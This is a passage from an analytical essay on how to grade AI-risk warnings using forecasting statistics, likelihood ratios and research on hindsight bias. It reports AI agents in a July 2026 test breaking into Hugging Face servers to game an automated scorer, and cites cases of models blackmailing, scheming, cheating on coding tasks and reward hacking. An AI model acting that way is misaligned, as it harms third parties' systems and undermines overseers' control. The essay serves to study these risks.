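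The correction makes scores noisier because it widens the gap between the score for yes and the score for no. The corrected gap is the ordinary gap divided by 1 − *m* − *f*, which for this panel is 0.8 / 0.7, or 1.14. If both error rates were 45 percent, the gap would be 8, and it would take a very large number of questions for the errors to average out. When the two rates add up to 1, the verdict carries no information and the formula can't be used because it divides by zero.

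The error rates are usually unknown, but Liu and Chen show that one can estimate them from how often people agree, without ever learning the truth. The method is to put each question to three people and record how often one of them says yes, how often two both do, and how often all three do. Over many questions, these frequencies determine both error rates, provided one also knows whether more or less than half of the events happened. That fact is necessary because people who reversed all their answers would agree with one another just as often.

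Liu and Chen tried the method on seven sets of human judgements, using other participants' answers in place of the truth. On art prices, it correctly detected that people were wrong more often than right for one of the two answers. On skin lesions, it underestimated participants' error rates, putting them at 13 and 29 percent when the true rates were 29 and 43 percent. For more than 1,000 people forecasting over 100 geopolitical events, its scores were close to the real Brier scores.

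These results are encouraging, but the method assumes that people's errors are independent given the true answer, and that each person's error rates are the same for every question. A panel grading AI warnings would probably break the first assumption. If most graders come from one camp and share a generous reading of "rogue", the method will count their agreement as accuracy.

### Weighting by votes or by probability

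The split-verdict rules have counterparts in the weather literature, which help show what *q* would have to mean. Candille and Talagrand (2008), in *Impact of observational error on the validation of ensemble prediction systems*, treat an uncertain observation as a probability distribution, much as the fractional rule treats an event as 40 percent true. In their simulations, forecasts scored this way looked less reliable than when observational error was ignored, meaning that stated probabilities matched observed frequencies less well. They also looked better at telling one situation from another.

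*Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) presents a counterpart to averaging over verdicts. It averages the scores a forecast would get under each possible truth, weighting each score by the probability of that truth given the observation. On average, the result equals the score the forecast would get if the truth were known, and it varies less.

Their guarantee depends on the weights being real probabilities, and a share of votes isn't a probability. If the graders are mostly competent and err independently, four yes votes out of ten make it very likely that the answer is no, so the right weight on "yes" would be far below 0.4. Calculating that weight requires the graders' error rates, which Ferro's correction also needs, and an estimate of how common such events are. For the 5 percent events above, a single yes from the panel means only a 19 percent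 chance that the event happened.

All these corrections assume that there is a fact behind the observation, such as whether a tornado touched down. Some disputes about AI are also about facts of this kind, for example whether agents reached a particular server. But if ten graders accept the same account of what the agents did in the Hugging Face break-in, and four count it as an "escape" while six don't, they are interpreting the warning differently. Correcting for an error rate won't settle that disagreement. Scoring each interpretation separately and publishing all the scores is more informative.

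### How striking out questions biases a record

An alternative is annulment, which means removing a question from the record because nobody can decide its outcome. Forecasting platforms have their own procedures for this. Annulment can make a good forecaster look bad, even though nobody gains or loses on the disputed question.

Suppose someone forecasts 100 events at 20 percent each, and 20 of them happen. This forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 20 percent chance happen 20 percent of the time. Now suppose that 10 of the 20 are so unclear that the graders annul them. Of the 90 events left, 10 happened, or 11 percent, so the forecaster seems to have exaggerated the danger almost twofold.

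The same annulments can reverse a ranking. Compare this forecaster with a rival who said 10 percent every time.

| | Said 20% | Said 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, all 100 questions | 0.160 | 0.170 |
| Average Brier score, after annulling 10 that happened | 0.107 | 0.099 |

After these annulments, a forecaster who gave the true risk scores worse than one who gave half of it. Anyone who expects such annulments therefore has a reason to say 11 percent from the start.

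The bias comes from annulling events and non-events at different rates. If the graders had annulled 2 of the 20 events and 8 of the 80 non-events, 18 events would remain among 90 cases, which is still 20 percent. If they had annulled 10 near misses among the non-events and no events, 20 of 90 would remain, or about 22 percent, and the forecaster would seem to have slightly underestimated the risk.

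For AI warnings, the first kind of bias seems to me the most likely in quiet fields, but it would be rash to assume it everywhere.

Someone can dispute some feature of almost any real incident, while a year without incidents leaves little to argue about. But an incident like the one at Hugging Face may count as a near miss for many warnings at once. A simple check is to report the record twice, counting every annulled question first as a yes and then as a no. In the example, this gives a range of 10 to 20 percent, which includes the true figure.

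Long-range warnings are especially likely to become hard to score. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that the world has more time to change in ways that stop a question from making sense. If the rules rely on a particular news outlet's reports and the outlet closes, nobody can settle the question unless the rules name a substitute.

### What one event can't settle, and what many can

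Even when the outcome is clear, a single event is weak evidence of whether a 10 percent forecast was accurate. Suppose a warner gives a danger 10 percent, a sceptic gives it 1 percent, and the true risk is 10 percent. Nine times out of ten, nothing happens. The sceptic then gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and the warner 0.01. Lower is better, so the sceptic scores better despite understating the risk tenfold.

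Repetition gradually corrects this. Over 30 unrelated dangers of the same kind, the warner has an 82 percent chance of the better total score, and over 90 dangers the chance is about 95 percent. A long record can also count against the warner. If 30 independent dangers each really had a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance that none would happen is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, so a record of 30 such warnings with no hits would be evidence that the warner's forecasts were too high.

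Elections illustrate how slowly such evidence builds up. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculate in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that a forecaster who calls 75 percent of presidential elections correctly needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 percent chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. Telling an ideal forecaster with 89 percent accuracy apart from a rival with 85 percent takes 2,588 years. Both figures rest on generous assumptions, such as that each election is independent of the last.

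Berry (2024), in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, replies that other statistical methods give useful answers much sooner. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because 95 percent is a demanding standard. After a single election, the 75 percent forecaster is three times as likely to be ahead of the coin-tosser as behind, which is some evidence, though weak.

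Asking more questions about the same period helps less when the forecasts share errors. In a US election, for example, a polling error tends to affect many of the 50 or so state results together. In Grimmer and colleagues' simplified model, if the errors in any two states had a correlation of 0.2 (an illustrative figure), 50 state forecasts would give a grader about as much information as five independent ones. Adding forecasts for thousands of counties would hardly raise that number.

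Forecasts about AI are linked in a similar way, since many of them depend on how quickly models improve. Someone who assumes rapid progress in every answer will tend to get very good or very bad results overall. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes this as a weakness of tests for AI forecasters. A gamble with equal chances of excellent results and complete failure is much more likely to top a ranking than a calibrated strategy is. The same applies to human pundits, so the person with the best record after a dramatic year may have taken the most risk rather than shown the best judgment.

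A set of forecasts can also show whether a forecaster knows more than the average rate. Brier's paper includes ten real rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. Saying "30 percent" every time would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. It would have scored 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain". The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.19, because they gave high probabilities on some occasions and low ones on others. Similarly, someone who gives a 10 percent warning for every new AI system could be calibrated without helping anyone tell which systems are more dangerous.

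Catastrophes are too rare to supply a record like this, and nobody would survive to score a correct forecast of human extinction. People who warn of catastrophe and sceptics can instead build a record on smaller, more frequent events, such as AI systems breaking out of tests. It is uncertain whether skill at forecasting those events carries over to catastrophes. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that success in forecasting sports or congressional races is good evidence of skill at forecasting presidential elections, and a break-in at one company differs at least as much from a global disaster.

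## When is a partial incident evidence for the larger catastrophe?

A break-in at one company can still be evidence about a global disaster, provided one view of AI made the break-in more probable than a rival view did. The likelihood ratio measures by how much: it is the probability of an event under one view divided by its probability under the other. Suppose that before July 2026 a warner had given an incident like the one at Hugging Face a 90 percent chance, and a sceptic had given it 60 percent. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. To apply it, convert a belief into odds and multiply:

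odds after the event = odds before × likelihood ratio.

An observer who puts 20 percent on the warner's view and 80 percent on the sceptic's has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 before the incident and 0.375 after it, so their belief in the warner's view rises from 20 to 27 percent. If the sceptic had given the incident only a 5 percent chance, the likelihood ratio would be 18, and the observer's belief would rise to 82 percent.

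The warner said the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the sceptic predicted. Judging what the July 2026 event proved therefore requires the sceptics' forecasts as much as the warners'. Both should date from before the event, because afterwards a sceptic has a reason to say that something like it was bound to happen, and a warner has a reason to deny that any sceptic thought so.

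If an incident would raise a belief, its absence has to lower it. Suppose the forecast chance of an incident is 90 percent if the belief is true and 60 percent if it is false. The likelihood ratio for "no incident" is then 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, which lowers the observer's belief from 20 to 6 percent. A warner who would not have become less confident after a summer without incidents can't claim an incident as much evidence for the warning.

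### Claims that fit everything, and quiet years

When a claim that fits almost any outcome comes true, it is very weak evidence for the theory behind it. A warner might give "Some AI system will do something alarming this year" a 99 percent chance, and a sceptic might give it 97 percent. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.02, so a reader who gave the warner's theory a 20 percent chance should stay at about 20 percent. An outcome can even be evidence against a theory that fits it. If a theory treats ten mutually exclusive outcomes as equally likely, it can give each at most 10 percent. If a rival theory gave 50 percent to the outcome that happened, the evidence favours the rival by a factor of at least five.

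Quiet years are weak evidence too. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at 2 percent and another at 20 percent. The first expects a quiet year with 98 percent probability and the second with 80 percent, so a quiet year favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.2. An observer who started undecided between the two would then give the lower figure a 55 percent chance of being right. Ten quiet years in a row would raise the ratio to 7.6 and that chance to 88 percent, but only if the yearly risk stays constant. Many people who warn of catastrophe expect the danger to come from much stronger AI than today's, so they would expect quiet years now.

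### From the incident to the catastrophe

An incident can support the warner's view and still leave the catastrophe unlikely. Suppose the warner's view implies a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and the sceptic's implies 1 percent. An observer who gives the warner's view a 20 percent chance of being right, and the sceptic's 80 percent, should put the risk at 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 1 = 6.8 percent. The incident raises this to 8.9 percent if it was 1.5 times as likely under the warner's view as under the sceptic's, and to about 25 percent if it was 18 times as likely.

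This calculation treats the warner's view as a package, and a person can be right about agents breaking out of tests but wrong about their ability to overpower humanity. There is a ceiling that holds without that assumption. An incident and a catastrophe can't both happen more often than the catastrophe does, so

P(catastrophe, given the incident) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(incident).

Someone who thought the incident was 90 percent likely beforehand can raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe by a factor of about 1.1 at most. Someone who thought it was 5 percent likely could raise theirs by a factor of up to 20, but they need not raise it that much.

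Pueyo infers that the later steps have become more likely because the agents took the early steps that doomers had predicted. The ceiling limits this inference. The more confident a doomer already was that the early steps would happen, the less those steps can raise that doomer's estimate of the last step. People who had thought the early steps far-fetched have the most to learn from July 2026.

### Is the theory behind the warnings unfalsifiable?

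In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the best-known theory of AI catastrophe, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. Barnett and colleagues summarise the book as arguing that current training methods give AIs alien preferences, and that once such AIs are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They object that the theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems and "only ever explains data after the fact".

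If they are right, the theory gives the same probability as its rivals to everything we could observe before the disaster. Its likelihood ratio is then always 1, so none of those observations should change our belief in it. Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't cite incidents in their favour, but that wouldn't make the theory false or less probable. The argument would then be about the starting belief, which has to come from reasoning.

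A reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter defended such reasoning. The commenter argued that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable, and that a sound logical argument is still a reason to worry. Barnett and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They ask that the theory behind the prediction have some support from existing systems, but don't require a hostile superintelligence as proof. That is fair, because an untested argument with many steps can fail at any of them.

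#### Evidence compared with what?

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing systems. Their online appendix lists six kinds of misbehaviour: a Claude model blackmailing and scheming, several models choosing to kill a person in a hypothetical scenario, a Claude model cheating on coding tasks, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT turning sycophantic after an update, and chatbots driving users to delusion and suicide. They say the list looks just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts, and unlike what we would expect if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are distinctly human, so the list fits a "human drives" theory better.

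Both comparisons can be correct, because a likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over a particular alternative. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of cheating on coding tasks were 60 percent if AIs have alien drives, 60 percent if they have human drives and 10 percent if it is easy to make them nice. Cheating would then favour alien drives over easy niceness by six to one, but it wouldn't favour alien drives over human ones. Barnett and colleagues have a good case that the list doesn't establish alien drives. They haven't shown that it is compatible with AI being easy to make safe, beyond noting that the behaviours are rare.

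Their own alternative, "human drives", has the weakness they criticise. People cheat, flatter, threaten and kill, so human drives could explain nearly any misconduct, and they don't say which behaviour would count against this explanation. S.K., who wrote a point-by-point reply, suggests that the unexplained fascination with spirals shown by several chatbots might. S.K. also argues that human drives would be little comfort, since keeping an AI with such drives from doing terrible things might be no easier than keeping Germans from endorsing Nazism was. One forum commenter similarly expects that a superintelligent human would be dangerous. Another fairly replies that this is a new argument and needs its own defence.

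#### Does good behaviour count?

Barnett and colleagues' most interesting evidence is that millions of people use AI every day, in situations no one trained it for, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replies that no existing model could survive on its own or take over, so plotting would gain it nothing. If that's right, an absence of plots from weak models is about as likely under the theory as under its rivals, so it provides almost no evidence for or against the theory.

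The reply solves one problem but raises another. Yudkowsky and Soares want misbehaviour to count for their theory and friendly behaviour to count for very little, because companies train models to seem friendly. Good behaviour can count for less than bad behaviour, but it must count for something if bad behaviour does. If a new model has a 30 percent chance of a serious lapse under their theory and a 10 percent chance under a rival, a lapse multiplies the odds in favour of their theory by 3, and a clean record multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78. Between four and five clean models would then cancel out one bad one.

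To show that suspicion of friendly AI is unreasonable, Barnett and colleagues imagine a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. This could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The cookies are little evidence either way, since a kind colleague and a careful poisoner are about equally likely to bring them. The example is persuasive because we know from long experience of offices that poisoners are extremely rare. That reasoning doesn't carry over well to the case in dispute, AIs more powerful than people, because we have no such experience of them.

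Warners can also claim too much for a correct prediction. One forum commenter objects to giving Yudkowsky credit for foreseeing "reward hacking", in which an AI earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want. Researchers already knew about the problem. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes a simulated cyclist that earned reward for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it went round in circles. If everyone in a field expects something, correctly predicting it has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

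#### What July 2026 adds

The essay appeared eight months before the Hugging Face incident, which weakens parts of its argument. Barnett and colleagues stress that harmful behaviour is rare, but in July most of the agents still active on the message board joined the attack. A single test with safeguards off shows that misconduct can become the norm among agents in the wrong conditions, but not that it is common in ordinary use.

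On the other hand, the essay names reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks, and an attempt to fool an automated scorer is very close to that, so both sides could have thought an incident of this sort fairly likely. The scale of the incident is harder to reconcile with the essay's view than the motive is. The agents' reasons don't clearly favour alien drives over human ones, since students also sometimes cheat and follow a crowd.

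Barnett and colleagues also argue that companies can make AI safe by the usual method of releasing, observing and repairing. The evidence from July is mixed. OpenAI's first repair failed within days, but attacks became far rarer when it reran the test under the conditions of its public product. Neither result tests Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim that the method will fail once an AI is strong enough to resist correction. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others. The July agents, which took over servers but couldn't prevent a shutdown, look like an early example of that period. The book's theory doesn't rule out such a period, so this too changes the odds only slightly.

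### What the two sides expected in 2023

Real probabilities from before the event show how the reasoning works better than invented ones do. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports some from an adversarial collaboration held in April and May 2023, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were 11 people concerned about AI, chosen partly on the advice of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is wider than it would be between typical experts.

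For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and held moderated calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

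Participants also forecast possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change at least one side's mind. Dividing one group's median forecast by the other's gives a rough likelihood ratio for each event.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Four peer-reviewed cases of AIs adopting subgoals such as self-preservation | 65% | 14% | 4.6 | 0.4 |
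| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.7 |
| Evaluators find that AIs can copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 | 0.8 |

Both sides expected progress in coding, so that progress doesn't favor either side. The groups disagreed substantially on the peer-reviewed cases, yet the median person in each said the answer wouldn't change their estimate of catastrophe. One concerned participant thought such cases were easy to produce. A high ratio in the table shows which group would have forecast an event better if it happened, but whether that event is evidence about human extinction is a separate question.

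The July 2026 incident comes closest to the fourth row. The full question counts autonomous hacking as power-seeking and requires that the AI cost at least $10 million to develop. OpenAI shut the runs down, though it is debatable whether stopping a test counts as disabling an AI. If it does, the ratio is 6, and an observer who gave the concerned group's outlook a 20 percent probability should now give it 60 percent.

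That would be a large update to base on forecasts that took about ten minutes each. It also assumes that the group that forecasts 2030 better also forecasts 2100 better, which Rosenberg and colleagues leave open. The participants expected to move less. The median sceptic expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20 percent if the event happened and 0.12 percent if it didn't. The concerned group's figures were 30 and 18 percent.

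### Why even a good crux closes so little of the gap

The last row of the table shows the best question the project found for reducing the disagreement between the sides. Learning the answer should close only about 5 percent of the gap, and most of that would come from the case where the event does not happen.

A frightening incident can be evidence for two people and still increase their disagreement, as the participants with the aliases Blake and Yael show. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and Yael put it at 22.9. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 percent and Blake only to 0.22, so they would be further apart. If evaluators found nothing by the end of 2030, Yael would come down to 19.4 percent and Blake would hardly move. Both thought this second outcome more likely. Averaged over the two outcomes, their gap should shrink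 from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

If the abilities had proved real, some participants would have changed their estimates in opposite directions. Kim, a sceptic, would have gone from 0.02 to 5 percent, because an AI that spreads like a virus seemed a serious danger. Ume, from the concerned group, would have dropped from 60 to 3 percent. Ume reasoned that a hostile AI with such abilities would either hide them or win, so an AI that displayed them to its testers was probably friendly.

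The July agents met only part of this description, since they gathered resources but did not copy themselves elsewhere or evade shutdown. They went beyond it in one respect, because nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Blake had said that an AI would be far less likely to do all these things unprompted in the real world than to pass an evaluator's test of them. By the logic of likelihood ratios, doing them unprompted should also be stronger evidence.

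Vagueness adds to the difficulty. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that worried people and sceptics may picture different events when they read the same question. When asked about an AI that resists being switched off, a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic imagines something that only technically qualifies. The two might agree about either event if they saw it.

Much of the disagreement is also about timing, which no incident before 2030 could settle. The groups gave similar chances, 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the sceptics, that AI would lead to at least one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in well-being. The concerned group placed most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics placed most of it later.

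### The harm that forecasters already expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which was behind the collaboration, has more recent forecasts from its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers given between May 19 and June 10, just before the Hugging Face incident. One question asked whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent and the median member of the public at 35 percent. The July break-in killed nobody and falls far short of that threshold.

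So a deadly AI accident would confirm what most of these forecasters already believe. By the ceiling above, an expert who puts the chance of such an accident at 62 percent can raise their estimate of a larger catastrophe by at most a factor of 1.6 after learning only that one has happened. For an expert who says 35 percent, the limit is 2.9.

They could learn more from an early accident. Experts see one chance in four that the event, if it happens at all, comes by 2031. That makes the overall chance of an event by then about 16 percent and raises the ceiling to a factor of about six. How much they learn also depends on the cause. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A power failure caused by faulty AI software would fit the expectations of people who have never worried about AI escaping human control, so it should do little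 to change their minds.

The panel gave much lower odds to a global catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The experts' median estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. An incident can therefore be evidence about catastrophe by showing how capable AI has become, whatever it reveals about an AI's motives. Suppose an observer gives the rapid scenario a 30 percent probability, and an incident is twice as likely in that scenario as in the slow one. After the incident, the observer's probability for the rapid scenario rises to 46 percent, and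 their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 rises from 4.4 to 5.7 percent. Someone who blames the July break-in entirely on bad engineering could still accept this update, because weaker agents couldn't have broken in, however careless their makers were.

### When an alarm makes the disaster less likely

An incident can also change what people do, and this can outweigh the information it provides. For the observer who put the risk of catastrophe at 6.8 percent, the incident raises belief in the warner's view from 20 to 27 percent. If it also provokes new safeguards that halve the danger under that view, from 30 to 15 percent, the risk falls to 0.27 × 15 + 0.73 × 1, or about 4.8 percent, even though the warner has become more credible. If the incident had been a great surprise, with a ratio of 18, the same safeguards would leave the risk at about 12 percent. They would have to remove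 nearly three quarters of the danger under the warner's view to bring the risk back to 6.8 percent.

The concerned participants in the 2023 study seem to have reasoned this way once they had time to think. They estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if two AI disasters occurred by 2030, the second larger than the first and no more than three years after it. The first had to kill 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage. Their median estimate was 37 percent when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17 percent when they spent about an hour, compared with 25 percent at the start of the project. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent because participants disagreed deeply about whether societies learn from disasters. The sceptics raised their estimate to 1.3 percent, since two such disasters would undermine their belief that people keep AI under control.

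Blake considered a milder case, in which an AI asked to help with a task like booking dinner tries to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Blake said that a limited warning shot "could decrease risk if it raised enough of an alarm", but that continuing or growing harm would be more worrying.

Lowering a forecast because people responded to an incident risks counting that response twice. A careful warner's original 30 percent already allows for some chance that people will react to early incidents, so only a stronger reaction than expected should lower it. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts during the project cited policy responses. One of them, who went from 25 to 20 percent, wrote that the seriousness of the people who mattered had "exceeded my (fairly high) expectations". By the same logic, a feeble response to an alarming incident is itself a reason for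 more concern.

Forecasts of the response are therefore as useful as forecasts of the incident. The 2026 panel's experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension didn't count because both models had already been released.

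Whether a response lowers the risk of catastrophe also depends on what it fixes. Better containment of tests would make another incident like July's less likely, but it would do much less to reduce a model's willingness to attack a stranger's servers for a higher score. If that willingness is what leads to catastrophe, a year without break-ins would look reassuring even though the danger had barely changed.

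## How does knowing the outcome distort the grading?

Nearly everyone who now grades old warnings about AI knows what happened in July 2026. The participants in the 2023 collaboration left dated numbers, but most people who report what they used to expect are relying on memory. Psychologists have found that once people know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was or how firmly they foresaw it. This hindsight bias can affect warners, sceptics and graders.

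### Telling people how the story ended

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the founding experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the event had ended. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four endings were false.

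| Outcome of the war | Average estimate, no ending given | Average estimate, told that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, readers gave an outcome a higher probability when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also changed which facts readers considered relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Readers who believed the British had won thought this much more relevant than readers who believed the Gurkhas had won.

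Knowing the outcome can also distort how a grader reads a long book of warnings. Such a book may describe engineered plagues, manipulated elections, robot armies and an AI that breaks out of a test. After an AI does break out of a test, that passage seems like the book's main warning, but a fair grader has to count the other passages too.

Thinking an event more likely after it happens can be reasonable. Someone who draws a blue ball from an urn of unknown contents should raise their estimate of the share of blue balls. The mistake is to believe that one would have given the higher estimate before the draw. Fischhoff asked 80 more students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, students guessed what others who did not know the outcome would say, and their guesses were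 8.7 points too high. A grader who asks what a reasonable person could have foreseen is doing much the same task.

In the first experiment, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. This could distort a comparison between forecasters. Suppose a warner gave an incident a 90 percent chance and a sceptic gave it 5 percent, a likelihood ratio of 18. Neither forecast was written down, and after the incident each person remembers odds twice as high as the real ones. The warner now recalls about 95 percent and the sceptic about 10, so the ratio falls to about 10. Both err in the same direction, but the sceptic gains more because the warner's probability was already close to 100 percent.

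### Remembering one's own forecast

People also misremember forecasts that they did write down. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested this in *I Knew It Would Happen*, using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Israeli students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten.

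After two weeks, 67 percent of the students tended to remember their forecasts as higher than they were for events they believed had happened. After several months, 84 percent did. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 percent tended to remember their forecasts as lower than they were, which is hardly better than chance. If the same holds for AI, an incident will distort people's memories of their forecasts more than a quiet year does.

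The students forgot how surprised they should have been. By their own account, 10 percent of the outcomes they had originally given no chance took place, but very few of the outcomes they later remembered rating below 30 percent did. Someone who misremembers their forecasts this way will feel little need to forecast differently next time.

Other studies find modest effects. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a person who doesn't about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. Both found larger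 effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, so real events like an AI incident should produce a somewhat smaller bias than the averages suggest.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60. One failure, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* by Seda and colleagues (2025), had 431 participants in Brazil. Its main tests found no difference, and an exploratory analysis of all the comparisons together put the effect at 0.12. The other failure, which also looked at depressive symptoms, may share participants with the Brazilian study and so may not be independent evidence. The bias seems real on average, but it would be unfair to assume that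 any particular person who claims foresight is misremembering.

### "I said so", "it had to happen" and "I knew it"

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, distinguishes three effects of knowing an outcome. People misremember what they predicted ("I said it would happen"), see the outcome as inevitable ("it had to happen"), or overrate their ability to foresee it ("I knew it would happen").

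Someone who wrote that AI "could" escape may now remember saying that it would. A sceptic who never mentioned the possibility may now find it obvious that agents with their safeguards off would escape, and conclude that the event taught us nothing. The second mistake is easier to miss because it sounds like a modest reading of the event rather than a boast.

The same person can be biased in one of these ways and not in another. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports an experiment in which participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them. They still remembered their own expectations as closer to what had happened than they had been. So a person who sincerely says "nobody could have seen this coming" may still misremember their own forecast.

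Motives can also distort the grading. According to Roese and Vohs, people who feel in control of a situation that goes wrong tend to play down how foreseeable it was, which protects them from blame, while bystanders tend to play it up, which makes them look knowledgeable. If so, we should expect an AI company to understate how much warning it had and outside commentators to overstate it. Toner's remark that such an incident was an "open secret" may well be accurate, but it came after the event, so memos or posts from before July would be much better evidence.

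A good explanation makes hindsight bias worse. Roese and Vohs report that the more coherent the story of an event, the more inevitable the event seems, and that surprising outcomes can produce especially strong bias once people have explained them. In one experiment, people who watched an animated reconstruction of a road accident showed more than twice as much bias as people who read text with a diagram. The Hugging Face incident now has several long and careful reconstructions. They are needed to establish the facts, but anyone who reads them will find it hard to imagine what staff could have known when they looked at a single security alert on June 27.

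People also tend to misdate their own changes of mind. In another experiment described by Roese and Vohs, participants gave running estimates as they watched events unfold, then later tried to reproduce those estimates. They remembered the rises and falls well but placed them too early. The sequence lasted less than a minute, so applying the result to years is a guess. Still, someone who became worried about AI in 2025 might sincerely remember being worried in 2023.

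### Judging the decision by its result

Outcome bias is separate from hindsight bias, which leads a grader to misjudge how probable the outcome was beforehand. A grader with outcome bias may get that probability right and still think a decision worse because it turned out badly.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to undergraduates, who understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good. In the first of five studies, each participant judged the same medical decisions twice, once with a good result and once with a bad one. Almost half thought the decision better when it succeeded, and most of the rest rated the two alike. That study had only 20 participants, but FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*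 records a successful replication from 2023. The bias may not extend to every kind of judgement. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to confirm an earlier finding that chance results affect people's judgements of how ethical a decision was.

If two AI companies run the same risky test with the same safeguards off, and by luck only one has a break-in, that company will look reckless and the other competent. Likewise, someone who warns of a small chance of disaster, based on good evidence, will look like a prophet if the disaster happens and a crank if it doesn't.

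The students in Baron and Hershey's study had a full account of what the decision maker knew, but graders of AI incidents rarely do. Without that account, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, because careless people have more accidents. Graders make an error if they keep counting the result after the records have shown what people knew and did.

### When nothing terrible happened

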